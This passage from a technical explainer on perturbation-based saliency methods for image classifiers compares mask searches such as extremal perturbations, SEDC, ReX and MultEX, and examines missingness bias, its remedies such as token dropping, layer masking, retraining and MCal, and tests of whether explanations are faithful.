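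The masking network's localisation error was 36.9% with GoogLeNet as the classifier, against 43.1% for the masks that Fong and Vedaldi optimised photo by photo. This is weak evidence that its masks explain the classifier better, because a network trained on 250,000 photos can learn the usual outline of a dog and draw it even when the classifier relied only on the nose. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masking network may have biases. The mask is also a prediction about the classifier, made without running the classifier on the perturbed photo. Running the classifier once or twice with the mask applied would show whether the prediction is right.

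They also give the masking network the true label in their localisation test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* omits it because users often want an explanation for a photo whose true class they don't know.

### Fixing the area

The deletion objective adds quantities that have no common unit: a score, an area and a measure of smoothness. Changing λ changes the mask, and nothing in the method tells the user which mask is right. Fong and colleagues avoid this by fixing the area in advance. For each area a, they look for the smooth mask that keeps exactly that fraction of the image and gives the highest score. They call the result an extremal perturbation. The smallest sufficient area is then

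a* = the smallest a whose best mask reaches a chosen score

The chosen score is the original photo's, measured as a logit. They try areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a target list of zeros and ones. Suppose an image has five pixels and the mask should keep 40% of them. The target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask whose sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.22. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the same total as the target but a squared difference of 1.20. Penalising this difference therefore enforces the area and pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The penalty still has a weight, but Fong and colleagues make it so large that its exact value hardly matters.

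They also replace the usual smoothing of the mask, which averages neighbouring values and so makes an isolated 1 much smaller. Their version takes the largest weighted value nearby, which keeps a 1 at 1 and still gives soft edges.

Repeating the search with several mask sizes shows which parts of the image matter most to the prediction. A 5% mask might keep an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard, and a 20% mask much more of the object. In a photo of a porcupine, keeping only about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photo.

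Fong and colleagues point out that an extremal mask also implies that no smaller mask reaches the chosen score. This holds only if the optimiser found the best mask at each area. The steps between areas are also coarse, so an a* of 20% means that the search succeeded at 20% and failed at 10%, and the true threshold could be 11%.

They also report that for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation photos, the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. But with the six areas listed, a photo with an a* of 5% or 10% passes automatically, because it doesn't have two smaller areas to compare.

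In the pointing test with VGG16, extremal perturbations scored 51.5% on the photo collection COCO, slightly more than RISE (50.8%) but less than Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method (54.2%). The search takes 1,600 steps per area. It can also select channels (separate maps of features) inside a network instead of pixels. In one example, 25 of the 528 channels in a layer of GoogLeNet were enough to keep the original class score.

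### Searching over ready-made regions

If the image is already divided into regions, the search can switch them on and off, which needs no gradients and rules out finely shaped masks. In 2014, Bolei Zhou and colleagues greyed out the least informative segment of a photo, then the next, until the network got the label wrong. The segments left just before the mistake form a small region that is sufficient for the network to predict the correct label.

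Vermeire and Martens instead search for a set of segments whose removal changes the label. They call this set an evidence counterfactual and require it to be irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its segments leaves the label unchanged. Their algorithm, SEDC, works as follows.

1. Hide each segment by itself and check whether the label changes.
2. If it never does, take the set whose removal lowered the score most and try adding each of the other segments.
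3. Repeat until the label changes, going back to an earlier set if that one now looks more promising.

In a photo of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments, the algorithm found two segments near the nose. With both replaced by the photo's mean colour, the network classified the photo as "French bulldog". The search needs at least 37 + 36 = 73 runs to reach a pair, far fewer than LIME's 1,000.

The smallest region that decides the prediction depends on what the label changes to. A chihuahua and a French bulldog have similar eyes, so hiding the nose is enough to change the prediction from one breed to the other, although most of the dog is still visible. A user who wants to know why the network classified the image as any kind of dog would have to keep hiding regions until the top prediction is no longer a dog breed.

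Building up the set step by step can also pick up unnecessary segments. Suppose a photo contains two retrievers, and hiding the lawn lowers the score by 0.03 while hiding either dog lowers it by 0.01. The search takes the lawn first and may end with the lawn and both dogs, although the two dogs would have been enough. Vermeire and Martens checked how often this happens on 100 photos of cats. They found a smaller set inside the answer for two photos and no smaller set for 96. The other two answers, with 16 and 23 segments, had too many subsets to check in 15 seconds. An irreducible set may still not be the smallest, because a different set elsewhere in the photo could be smaller.

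SEDC took 2.8 seconds per photo on average, compared with 26 for LIME and 35 for SHAP. It draws no random masks, so it returned the same segments in every run. Of the segments that LIME picked in any of ten runs, 68% appeared in all ten, compared with 60% for SHAP. Removing SEDC's segments also changed the label every time, but this isn't an independent test because SEDC's search stops when the label changes.

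A second version, SEDC-T, continues until the network ranks a class chosen by the user first. If the user chooses the correct class for a misclassified photo, the segments show what kept the network from predicting it. In a photo of a beacon that the network labelled "missile", the segments covered clouds that look like an exhaust plume. The search reached the correct class within 15 seconds for 86% of 2,121 misclassified photos. Many of the failures were photos of a computer mouse that the network had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". Those photos also contained the object the network named, so its answer was arguably right.

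Anchors, a 2018 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, defines a sufficient region more strictly. As Vermeire and Martens describe it, the segments must preserve the label however the rest of the image changes. A dog's head that keeps its label on plain grey but loses it on a street scene isn't an anchor. This guards against results that depend on one choice of replacement. No algorithm can try every possible background, so in practice the guarantee is based on a sample of them.

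### Ranking pixels by responsibility

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) define an explanation as a set of pixels that keeps the top label when a fixed value replaces all other pixels, with no smaller subset that does the same. Finding such a set exactly would take far too long, so their tool, ReX, approximates one without first segmenting the image.

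ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them. A rectangle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. If the top left rectangle keeps the label "bus" by itself, its responsibility is 1. If the label needs both rectangles on the left, each gets 1/2. (The paper's pseudocode counts hidden rectangles instead, which gives different values, but its worked example uses this rule.)

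ReX then cuts each rectangle in the smallest sufficient combination into four again, keeping the other rectangles in that combination visible. It stops when the pieces are under 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility. It repeats this from 20 random starts, averages the results, ranks the pixels and reveals them in that order until the original label returns.

Chockler and colleagues also applied this last step to the rankings of other methods. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photo that had to be revealed under each ranking. ViT is a transformer, unlike the other two networks.

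| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three networks and took about six seconds per photo. KernelSHAP's poor result may be due more to its settings than to Shapley values, since all the tools ran with their defaults.

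A smaller region isn't always a better explanation. The method stops revealing more of the image as soon as the label ranks first among 1,000 classes, even if its score is low. The perturbed images also look nothing like photos. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare networks, notes that almost every image ReX creates is out of distribution.

Another test used photos with an added black patch that didn't change the label. About 97% of the pixels ReX selected lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME and 92% for KernelSHAP, even though KernelSHAP's regions covered two-thirds of the photo. The patch therefore probably fills about a tenth of the image, in which case LIME's pixels fell outside it no more often than randomly chosen ones would have.

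### Choosing regions that complement each other

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, choose a fixed number of regions that together maximise the sum of four scores.

- Confidence is high when a specially trained network is certain about the visible regions.
- Effectiveness is high when the chosen regions differ from one another, which discourages near-duplicates.
- Consistency is high when the visible regions produce internal features similar to those of the whole photo or the class.
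- Collaboration is high when the rest of the photo no longer produces such features.

Consistency corresponds to the preservation game and collaboration to the deletion game. At each step, the greedy algorithm adds the region that raises the sum most.

A greedy search can give very poor results, but it is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible sum if the sum is submodular. A sum is submodular if a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Chen and colleagues prove that their sum is submodular, but only on the assumption that each added region contributes to the explanation.

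The dog-walker classifier violates this assumption because it needs all three objects at once. Adding the dog to an empty image doesn't raise the class score, but adding it to an image that already contains the leash and the person raises the score to its full value. The class score therefore isn't submodular, and neither is any objective that closely follows it. The guarantee covers regions that can partly replace each other, but not regions that work only together.

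On 600 bird photos, the method improved the rankings of HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output. The insertion score rose from 0.684 to 0.726 and the deletion score fell from 0.065 to 0.061. Part of the improvement comes from HSIC-Attribution's own ranking, which the method uses to group small patches into regions. With a plain 7 by 7 grid instead, the deletion score was 0.106, worse than HSIC-Attribution alone.

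Chen and colleagues also searched 400 misclassified bird photos for regions that favour the correct species. The highest score they found for that species averaged 0.45, or 0.52 with a 10 by 10 grid, compared with 0.25 for HSIC-Attribution. They interpret the parts left out as the cause of the mistake, which seems premature because a search through many combinations may find one that scores well by chance. Replacing only those parts in the original photo would test this more directly.

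### More than one smallest region

All these methods can return a single region, but a photo may have several that are each enough for the prediction. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided ImageNet photos into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for small sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original score. They used beam search, which extends several promising sets at once instead of only the best. With the network VGG, ten patches or fewer were enough for 80% of the photos.

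According to their summary, a photo has about two such sets with no patch in common, and about five if two sets may share one patch. But in their more detailed figures, 79% of photos have one separate set and 15% have two, which gives an average of about 1.2 rather than two.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, a tool that finds several such regions in one image. MultEX moves a circle over ReX's responsibility map, enlarges it until the part of the image inside gets the right label, then removes unnecessary pixels. It repeats this from many random starting points and keeps regions that don't overlap. Of 3,923 ImageNet photos classified by a ResNet-50, 92% had at least two separate regions that each kept the top label. The figure fell to 48% when each region also had to keep 90% of the original score. The number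 of explanations a photo has therefore depends heavily on how much of the score a region must keep.

An image can have a very large number of minimal explanations if they are allowed to overlap. Suppose a classifier labels a photo "lawn" when at least five of its ten regions are green, and all ten are green. Any five regions then form a minimal explanation, so there are 252.

A user who looks at only one region can miss others that keep the same label. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled one photo "racket", and MultEX found three small regions that keep this label. Two included part of the racket and scored about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts and scored 0.25.

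An image can have several sufficient regions, which also explains why a good map can have a bad deletion score. In a photo of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four separate regions that each gave the right label. The classifier's score for that label stayed high until the deletion had removed all four.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that a sufficient region and a destroying region always overlap if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that it never drops a label when more of the photo is revealed. If they didn't overlap, removing the destroying region would leave the sufficient one fully visible, and the classifier would keep the label. In a photo of two retrievers, each dog is a smallest sufficient region, and the smallest destroying region contains both. Real classifiers are only roughly monotonic, since revealing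 the owner in the retriever photo lowers the dog's score. But the overlap holds for every classifier if the region is sufficient whatever the rest of the image contains, as Anchors requires.

Shitole and colleagues show several regions in one graph. The small sufficient sets are at the top, and below each are versions with one patch missing, along with their scores. In a study with 100 participants, people saw two partly covered versions of a photo and guessed which the network would score higher. Those with the graph were right significantly more often than those with an ordinary heat map. This task measures whether the explanation helps people predict what the classifier will do, rather than which picture they find clearer.

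Without a special tool, a user can hide the first sufficient region and run the search again. If the network still predicts the same label, the photo contains further evidence, and the new search can locate it. Hiding only the shorts in the tennis photo wouldn't reveal much, because the racket alone could be enough for the network to predict "racket". Photos of players in similar shorts but without rackets would be a better test. If the network still predicts "racket", it has learned to use the clothes or something else that usually appears with them.

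## When the replacement itself changes the prediction

Every method described so far treats a fall in the class score as a sign that the hidden region mattered, but the replacement can also lower the score by itself. Suppose twenty small black squares scattered over the lawn cut the retriever's score from 0.80 to 0.40, while filling the same squares with other grass leaves it at 0.79. The squares hid almost no evidence, so nearly all of the drop comes from the black color. This is missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by the replacement rather than by the loss of what it covered.

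Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the effect of masking into lost content, added colour and the shape of the mask. An explanation should measure only the lost content. The added colour can suggest another class, as when a network labels a blacked-out prairie grouse "black grouse". The mask's shape can reveal the object's class, as the band-aid's outline did, making the background seem more important than it is.

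### Mazes and crosswords

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the problem its name in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photos into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, then tested a ResNet-50 on the photos as they blacked out more and more patches. With a random half of the patches blacked out, the predictions shifted from a roughly even spread over the classes towards a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model classified a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they removed.

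Lost evidence can't explain why the predictions flipped so quickly, because they also flipped quickly when the least important patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. If the network had only lost information, it should have mistaken the flatworm for another soft sea creature.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that blacking out the most important patches first changed fewer predictions than blacking out patches in random order. Averaged over the whole range from no patches hidden to all of them, the share of predictions that stayed the same was 0.359 with the most important patches first and 0.193 in random order. This is apparently because the important patches form a blob, while scattered black squares look like a crossword. With quickshift superpixels, the order had the expected effect, and the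 share was 0.134 with the most important first and 0.415 in random order.

Jain and colleagues also tried the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and the ResNet's predictions shifted in much the same way. A blur with σ = 10 reduced the bias but did not remove it, and a person could still roughly identify many photos blurred all over. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones, but SLIC superpixels caused a lot. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest blurring and inpainting as good ways to erase information, but note that there is no agreed best method.

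### How the bias reaches LIME

If every masked image's score fell by the same amount, LIME would suffer little, because only the constant in its linear model would change. If hiding a region lowered the score by an extra 0.02 regardless of its content, every coefficient would rise by 0.02. Two regions with true coefficients of 0.03 and 0 would then get 0.05 and 0.02, so the ranking would stay the same but the irrelevant region would look fairly important. The real bias also depends on how the hidden regions are arranged, which a linear model can't represent and which can change the ranking too.

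To see how much the colour matters, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the patches that LIME ranked highest. For the ResNet-50, the two lists of patches agreed little more than random lists would.

Some of this disagreement may come from sampling, since LIME had only about five perturbed images per patch. Comparing the colours with random lists doesn't separate the effect of sampling from that of colour, but a comparison with a second run in the same colour would.

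They also removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Removing patches in the order LIME ranked them for the ResNet flipped its predictions about as fast as using a ranking made for a different network or a random one. The masks that Fong and Vedaldi's method learned did no better. But this test also used black patches, and black patches anywhere were enough to flip the label, so the result doesn't show that the explanations were random.

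### Measuring the shift

Counting predicted classes before and after masking gives a simple measure of the bias. Jain and colleagues use the entropy of the predicted classes:

H = −Σ q(c)·ln q(c)

Here q(c) is the share of masked images that the classifier assigns to class c. If the masked images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, H is ln 1000, or 6.9. If the classifier labels half of them "maze" and the rest stay evenly spread over the other classes, H falls to 4.15.

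Entropy doesn't take account of which classes were common to begin with. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

bias = Σ q(c)·ln(q(c)/p(c))

where p(c) is the share of unmasked images in class c. The result is 0 if masking leaves the class shares unchanged. In the "maze" example it is 6.9 − 4.15, or about 2.8. The formula gives infinity if a class appears among the masked images and never among the originals, so with many classes it needs a large sample.

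A positive value doesn't prove that there is any bias, however. Suppose a classifier for brain scans outputs "tumour" whenever it finds a marker that one hospital prints in a corner patch, and "healthy" otherwise. Half the scans have the marker. Black patches affect this classifier only by covering the marker, so it has no missingness bias. If we hide each patch with probability 1/2, the marker disappears from half of the marked scans, and the share of "tumour" predictions falls from 50% to 25%. The measure is then

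0.25·ln(0.25/0.5) + 0.75·ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.13

although the whole shift comes from lost evidence. For comparison, Sridhar and colleagues measured an average of 0.118 for a real classifier of brain scans. They have better evidence of bias in another test. The classifier still drifted towards "healthy" when they left the central patches visible, where a tumour is most likely to be.

### Dropping tokens

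A convolutional network such as ResNet slides small filters over a rectangular grid, so it needs a value at every position. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so we can remove a region without filling it in. We delete the region's tokens after adding the position information and pass the rest to those layers.

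These layers use attention, in which each token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and we drop the first, the weights of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If we blacked out its patch instead, the token would remain and still influence the average.

Jain and colleagues tested this on ViT-S, a transformer about the same size as the ResNet-50. With half the tokens dropped, its predictions were still spread almost evenly over the classes. When a label did change, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest now flipped predictions faster than removing patches ranked at random or by another network's explanation. Dropping tokens uses no colour, so LIME's results necessarily agreed perfectly across the eight colours.

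They ran a similar test on 21,634 photos of people from COCO, using networks that list every object in a picture. They removed each person except where another object's box overlapped, then compared the lists of the remaining objects. The transformer's list changed less than the ResNet's.

The ability to drop tokens explains only part of the difference. Even with blacked-out patches, a ViT-S showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than it did with dropped tokens. Something else about the transformer, or its training, must make it less sensitive to black squares.

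Dropping tokens adds no computation, but it requires access to a transformer's internals. It also removes whole patches. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch belongs to the hidden region, so hiding a watermark of 15 by 15 pixels usually removes four tokens, or 1,024 pixels instead of 225. Learned masks with values between 0 and 1 don't work with this method, since a token can only be kept or dropped. And because the remaining tokens keep their positions, they could in principle still reveal the shape of the gap to the transformer.

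### Keeping the gap out of a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi built a rough equivalent for convolutional networks, which they call layer masking. Before each layer, the method fills a strip inside the gap with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters don't meet a sharp edge. The strip needs to be only as wide as the layer's filter, often three values. The method then applies the layer and passes the result and an updated mask to the next one. At the end, the network averages over the visible positions only.

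They then ran LIME with about 200 SLIC superpixels on 512 photos, using 500 perturbed images for each. After they greyed out the 20 superpixels that LIME ranked highest, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.740 when LIME's perturbed images had used black, 0.574 when they had used grey, and 0.406 when they had used layer masking. Lower accuracy is better here. Greying out the superpixels should have favoured the explanations made with grey, so the result for layer masking is fairly convincing.

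The method changes how every layer runs and has to be adapted to each type of network. It also disturbs networks that already handle grey patches well.

### Training on masked images

Black squares may change a network's predictions because its training images contained none, so one remedy is to include them in training. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 with half of each photo's patches blacked out at random. Its predictions then flipped much more slowly as patches were blacked out, and LIME's explanation of the retrained network beat the random ranking. The same retraining made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens. Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

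Many newer networks have had a version of this training by accident, because common recipes cover parts of the training photos with grey to improve accuracy. The table shows the effect in Balasubramanian and Feizi's results, giving the average share of predictions that stayed the same as 16-pixel patches were removed in random order.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.128 | 0.197 | 0.487 |
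| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.193 | 0.253 | 0.608 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 0.671 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 0.278 | 0.633 | 0.619 |
| EfficientNet | 0.261 | 0.686 | 0.581 |

The newer recipe more than triples the ResNet's result with black patches, without any change to its architecture. MobileNet and EfficientNet were also trained with grey, and grey patches harm their results far less than black ones do. A colour can therefore be nearly neutral for one network and destructive for another, so it helps to check the training recipe before choosing a colour.

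Such training doesn't remove the effect of the mask's shape. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid objects with masks that followed their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and swapped the diagonally opposite ones. This keeps the area and the colour but breaks up the outline. Even after the newer training, the ResNet seemed to use the outline to recognise classes such as sunglasses and megaliths.

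### Weighting and correcting the scores

A user who can only send images to a classifier and read its output can't retrain it. More natural replacements, such as inpainting, don't require access to the network, but they take more computation and can restore the evidence the mask was meant to remove. The remaining option is to adjust the scores.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, multiply the score for each perturbed image by an estimate of how much that image resembles the training data. The estimate is 1 for images at least as typical as the original and 0 for those no more typical than a fully greyed-out one. They prefer this to discarding unusual images, because a cut-off is hard to choose and treats all the images above it alike. However, the multiplication can't raise a score, so it helps when an unusual image gets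 a confident score for the class being explained, but not when the black squares have pushed the score down.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, can move scores in either direction. It takes the classifier's logits z for a masked image and replaces them with

R(z) = W·z + b

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants, one for each class. To choose them, MCal collects pairs of original and masked images and minimises the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction for the masked image and the class that the classifier gave the original. Cross-entropy is −ln of the probability assigned to that class. It is 0.36 if the corrected output gives the class 0.70, and 1.20 if it gives 0.30.

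In one illustration, the classifier gives a masked scan with a visible tumour a 70% probability of "healthy" and 30% of "tumour". MCal changes these to 40% and 60%. If W leaves the logits unchanged, b must raise the tumour logit by 1.25 relative to the healthy logit.

The objective is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, and each run took at most five seconds. The bias grows with the share of the image that is hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate W and b for each masking rate. They tested the method on a ViT-B/16, blacking out patches at 16 rates, from none to 15 out of 16. The table gives the average divergence for the three image sets in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*.

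| Remedy | Brain scans | Chest X-rays | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Ignoring masked patches in attention | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

MCal reduced the divergence by a factor of 16 to 44. Retraining did better on the brain scans and worse on the other two sets. The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because it used a separate correction for each rate while the retrained network had to handle all of them. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction for all rates usually does worse than retraining.

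Ignoring the masked patches barely helped and made the results on brain scans worse, which seems to contradict Jain and colleagues. The marker example suggests that this is partly because a tumour classifier's prediction will move towards "healthy" as more of the scan disappears, even if the classifier ignores the gaps, and this shift counts as bias in the divergence. The medical classifiers may also have learned to rely on a complete set of patches.

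MCal's low values partly result from how it is fitted. When the fit is complete, b makes the average corrected probability of each class equal to that class's share of the original predictions, at least on the images used for fitting. A correction could do this without recovering any information about the individual scan. Accuracy on masked images is a more independent test, and MCal was at least as accurate as the uncorrected classifier on those images.

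The number of parameters limits where the method works well. A brain scan classifier with four classes needs 20 for each masking rate, but one for ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs about a million, so the method can easily overfit. Restricting W to its diagonal cuts this to 2,000 but prevents evidence for "maze" from counting towards "retriever". MCal also needs the logits, which some online services don't provide.

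### Does the corrected model still explain the original?

A retrained network has different weights and may use different evidence. Suppose the original recognises retrievers only by the head. If retraining hides the head half the time, the network has to learn to use the body as well. An explanation of the retrained network would then highlight both, even though the original uses only the head. Jain and colleagues make the same objection to retraining. The objection doesn't apply if the user deploys the retrained network and explains that one.

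MCal keeps the original network and learns from its predictions instead of the true labels, so it reproduces the network's mistakes too. But it can hide a real effect of masking, because its training favors the original class even when the mask covers the evidence for that class.

In the marker example, the classifier's uncorrected output is "healthy" both for scans with no marker and for scans whose marker is masked. At a masking rate of 1/2, these make up a half and a quarter of all scans. A third of the scans with this output were therefore originally classified as "tumour", so the best correction changes their tumour score from 0 to 1/3. Covering the marker then appears to lower the score by 0.67 instead of 1. With 15 of 16 patches hidden, the apparent drop is only 0.52. This is still enough to identify the marker, but the drop for a weaker cue might be too small to notice.

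The example also gives a reason to take MCal's results seriously. In the example, the best correction leaves "healthy" ahead at 2/3, so the predicted classes don't change and the divergence stays at 0.13. On the real scans, the divergence nearly vanished after correction, which suggests that much of the shift was distortion rather than lost evidence.

Whether MCal gives better explanations is less certain. Sridhar and colleagues found that, on the brain scans, showing only the regions LIME ranked highest preserved more of the score with the corrected classifier. Hiding those regions also lowered the score less, which they interpret as robustness. Both results would follow if the correction raised the score of every masked image, whatever the ranking. Testing the rankings made with and without MCal on the same classifier would show whether the rankings themselves improved.

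Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, use a much narrower correction because they worry that arbitrary changes to the output could distort the behaviour the user wants to explain. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by one number T, which depends on the share of the image that is hidden. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, T = 2 reduces the higher probability from 0.98 to 0.88. Unlike MCal's matrix, which can reverse the order of the classes, ReCalX always preserves it.

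They also prove a formula that separates lost evidence from unreliable scores. If we measure a classifier's error by cross-entropy, the improvement from showing a set of regions, compared with hiding everything, is

baseline bias + information − calibration error

The baseline bias measures how far the output for a fully hidden image is from the true class frequencies. The information is what the output reveals about the true class, and the calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the real ones. ReCalX reduces the calibration error and leaves the information unchanged. It can't fix a prediction that has changed to "maze", because it doesn't change which class ranks first.

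A change in the prediction that looks like an artefact of the replacement may reflect evidence the classifier really uses. If a classifier treats the absence of a collar as evidence for "wolf", covering a husky's collar should raise the wolf score, and it would be wrong to remove this rise as an artefact. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond when something is absent. One network in the paper had learned a shortcut that was present in half of its training images, and it scored 0.41 on images with the shortcut reversed. Correcting only for what was present raised this to 0.46, and correcting for what was absent as well raised it to 0.64.

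### Do newer models show less bias?

Training seems to matter at least as much as age, as the two ResNet-50s in the earlier table show. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of the contrast that Jain and colleagues found, in which a ResNet-50 mislabels masked photos that transformers classify correctly after dropping the masked tokens. But the medical classifiers that Sridhar and colleagues tested in 2026 were also transformers, and black patches clearly affected them. Sridhar and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with architecture and dataset.

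Masked autoencoders look promising for reducing the bias because they learn by reconstructing images from a small share of their patches. But they usually get further training on complete images before they serve as classifiers, which could bring some of the bias back. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Sridhar and colleagues tested one.

For models that combine images and language, the evidence is indirect. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masked relevant parts of pictures and compared the models' written reasoning before and after. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, 79% of the reasoning steps changed, compared with 93% to 96% for GPT-4o and two smaller open models. All four models are now old. More importantly, the reasoning should change when the relevant part disappears, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from the mask itself rather than the missing content.

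### Checking a classifier for the bias

Counting the predicted classes requires only the classifier and a few hundred ordinary photos. The user hides a quarter, half and three-quarters of each photo's regions at random, using the same regions and replacement as the planned explanation, and lists the labels that become more common. If "crossword puzzle" is never predicted for 500 original photos but is predicted for 60 of the masked ones, the replacement is unsuitable.

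When there are few classes, it is useful to compare average probabilities as well as labels. A classifier with accurate probabilities would give a scan with a hidden marker a tumour score of 1/3, so the average over all scans would be 0.25·1 + 0.75·(1/3) = 0.5, the same as without masks. A large change in the average therefore suggests a distortion, even when lost evidence could explain the change in labels.

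It also helps to mask only places that shouldn't matter, as Sridhar and colleagues did at the edges of the scans. If the label changes anyway, either the background matters or the replacement itself caused the change, and trying a second replacement can help to tell which. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing the suspected regions with 32 random ones that cover 12.5% of the image. It still calls its masking tests inconclusive, because both kinds of mask can make the image unlike the training data.

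To test how much an explanation depends on the replacement, the user can run LIME with two replacements and the same random masks, so that sampling can't cause the differences. The user can then compare the top five regions from each run using the Jaccard coefficient, which averages about 0.06 for two random lists of five from 50 regions. If a run with black squares and a run with white squares give 0.2, while two runs with black squares and different masks give 0.7, the colour strongly affects the ranking. If both comparisons give 0.2, the user needs to run LIME with more perturbed images before judging the effect of colour.

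High agreement is weaker evidence, because an image masked with either black or white squares can look like a crossword. Repeating the run with larger regions, or with a blur strong enough to hide the object, changes the pattern as well as the colour.

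## Testing whether an explanation is right

An explanation can be wrong even when the replacement pixels hardly disturb the classifier. It is right, or faithful, if the regions it ranks highest are the ones the classifier responds to. Nobody knows those regions in advance for an ordinary trained network, so most tests are indirect. The quickest tests take minutes but can only expose a bad explanation. More demanding tests need groups of people, retrained networks or networks built by hand.

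### Repeating the run

Repeating LIME with new random masks shows sampling noise, but an explanation that stays the same may still be wrong. An edge detector, an example mentioned in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022), would return the same map on every run without using the classifier.

A harder version of this test also retrains part of the network. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They left six pretrained networks unchanged and trained a small add-on for each to predict the ratings from its features. They trained each add-on ten times, with different random starts and training images. They explained the predictions using LIME with up to 150 SLIC superpixels and 1,200 perturbed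 images.

LIME's maps from different trainings of the same network had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. These figures overstate the stability, because most of each network never changed. Maps from different networks agreed only weakly, even after the ten maps for each network were averaged, so random variation between trainings can't be the main reason for the disagreement. When the masked regions were small squares, the correlations were near zero for almost every pair of networks.

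Two of the networks predicted people's ratings almost equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.63. Re Depaolini and Hasson call such explanations non-identifiable, meaning that good predictions don't determine which explanation is right. The models must have made different mistakes, though, because averaging the predictions of all 60 raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73.

The disagreement also doesn't prove that any map is wrong, since each network may use different evidence. Two of the six networks seem to have predicted authenticity from image quality, because their predictions were almost unrelated to the authenticity ratings once quality was taken into account. LIME's linear models also fitted only moderately well, with an R² of about 0.43 to 0.60. Even a stable map from one network can't show what makes an image look fake to people.

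### Trying a second replacement

A second replacement can show that a ranking depends on one colour or one kind of blur, but it can't reveal a fault that both replacements share.

The scores that grade explanations need the same check. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) measured deletion scores, where lower is better, for three methods on handwritten digits: KernelSHAP; saliency, which uses the size of the gradient at each pixel; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network's layers.

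| Method | Test with noise | Test with blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

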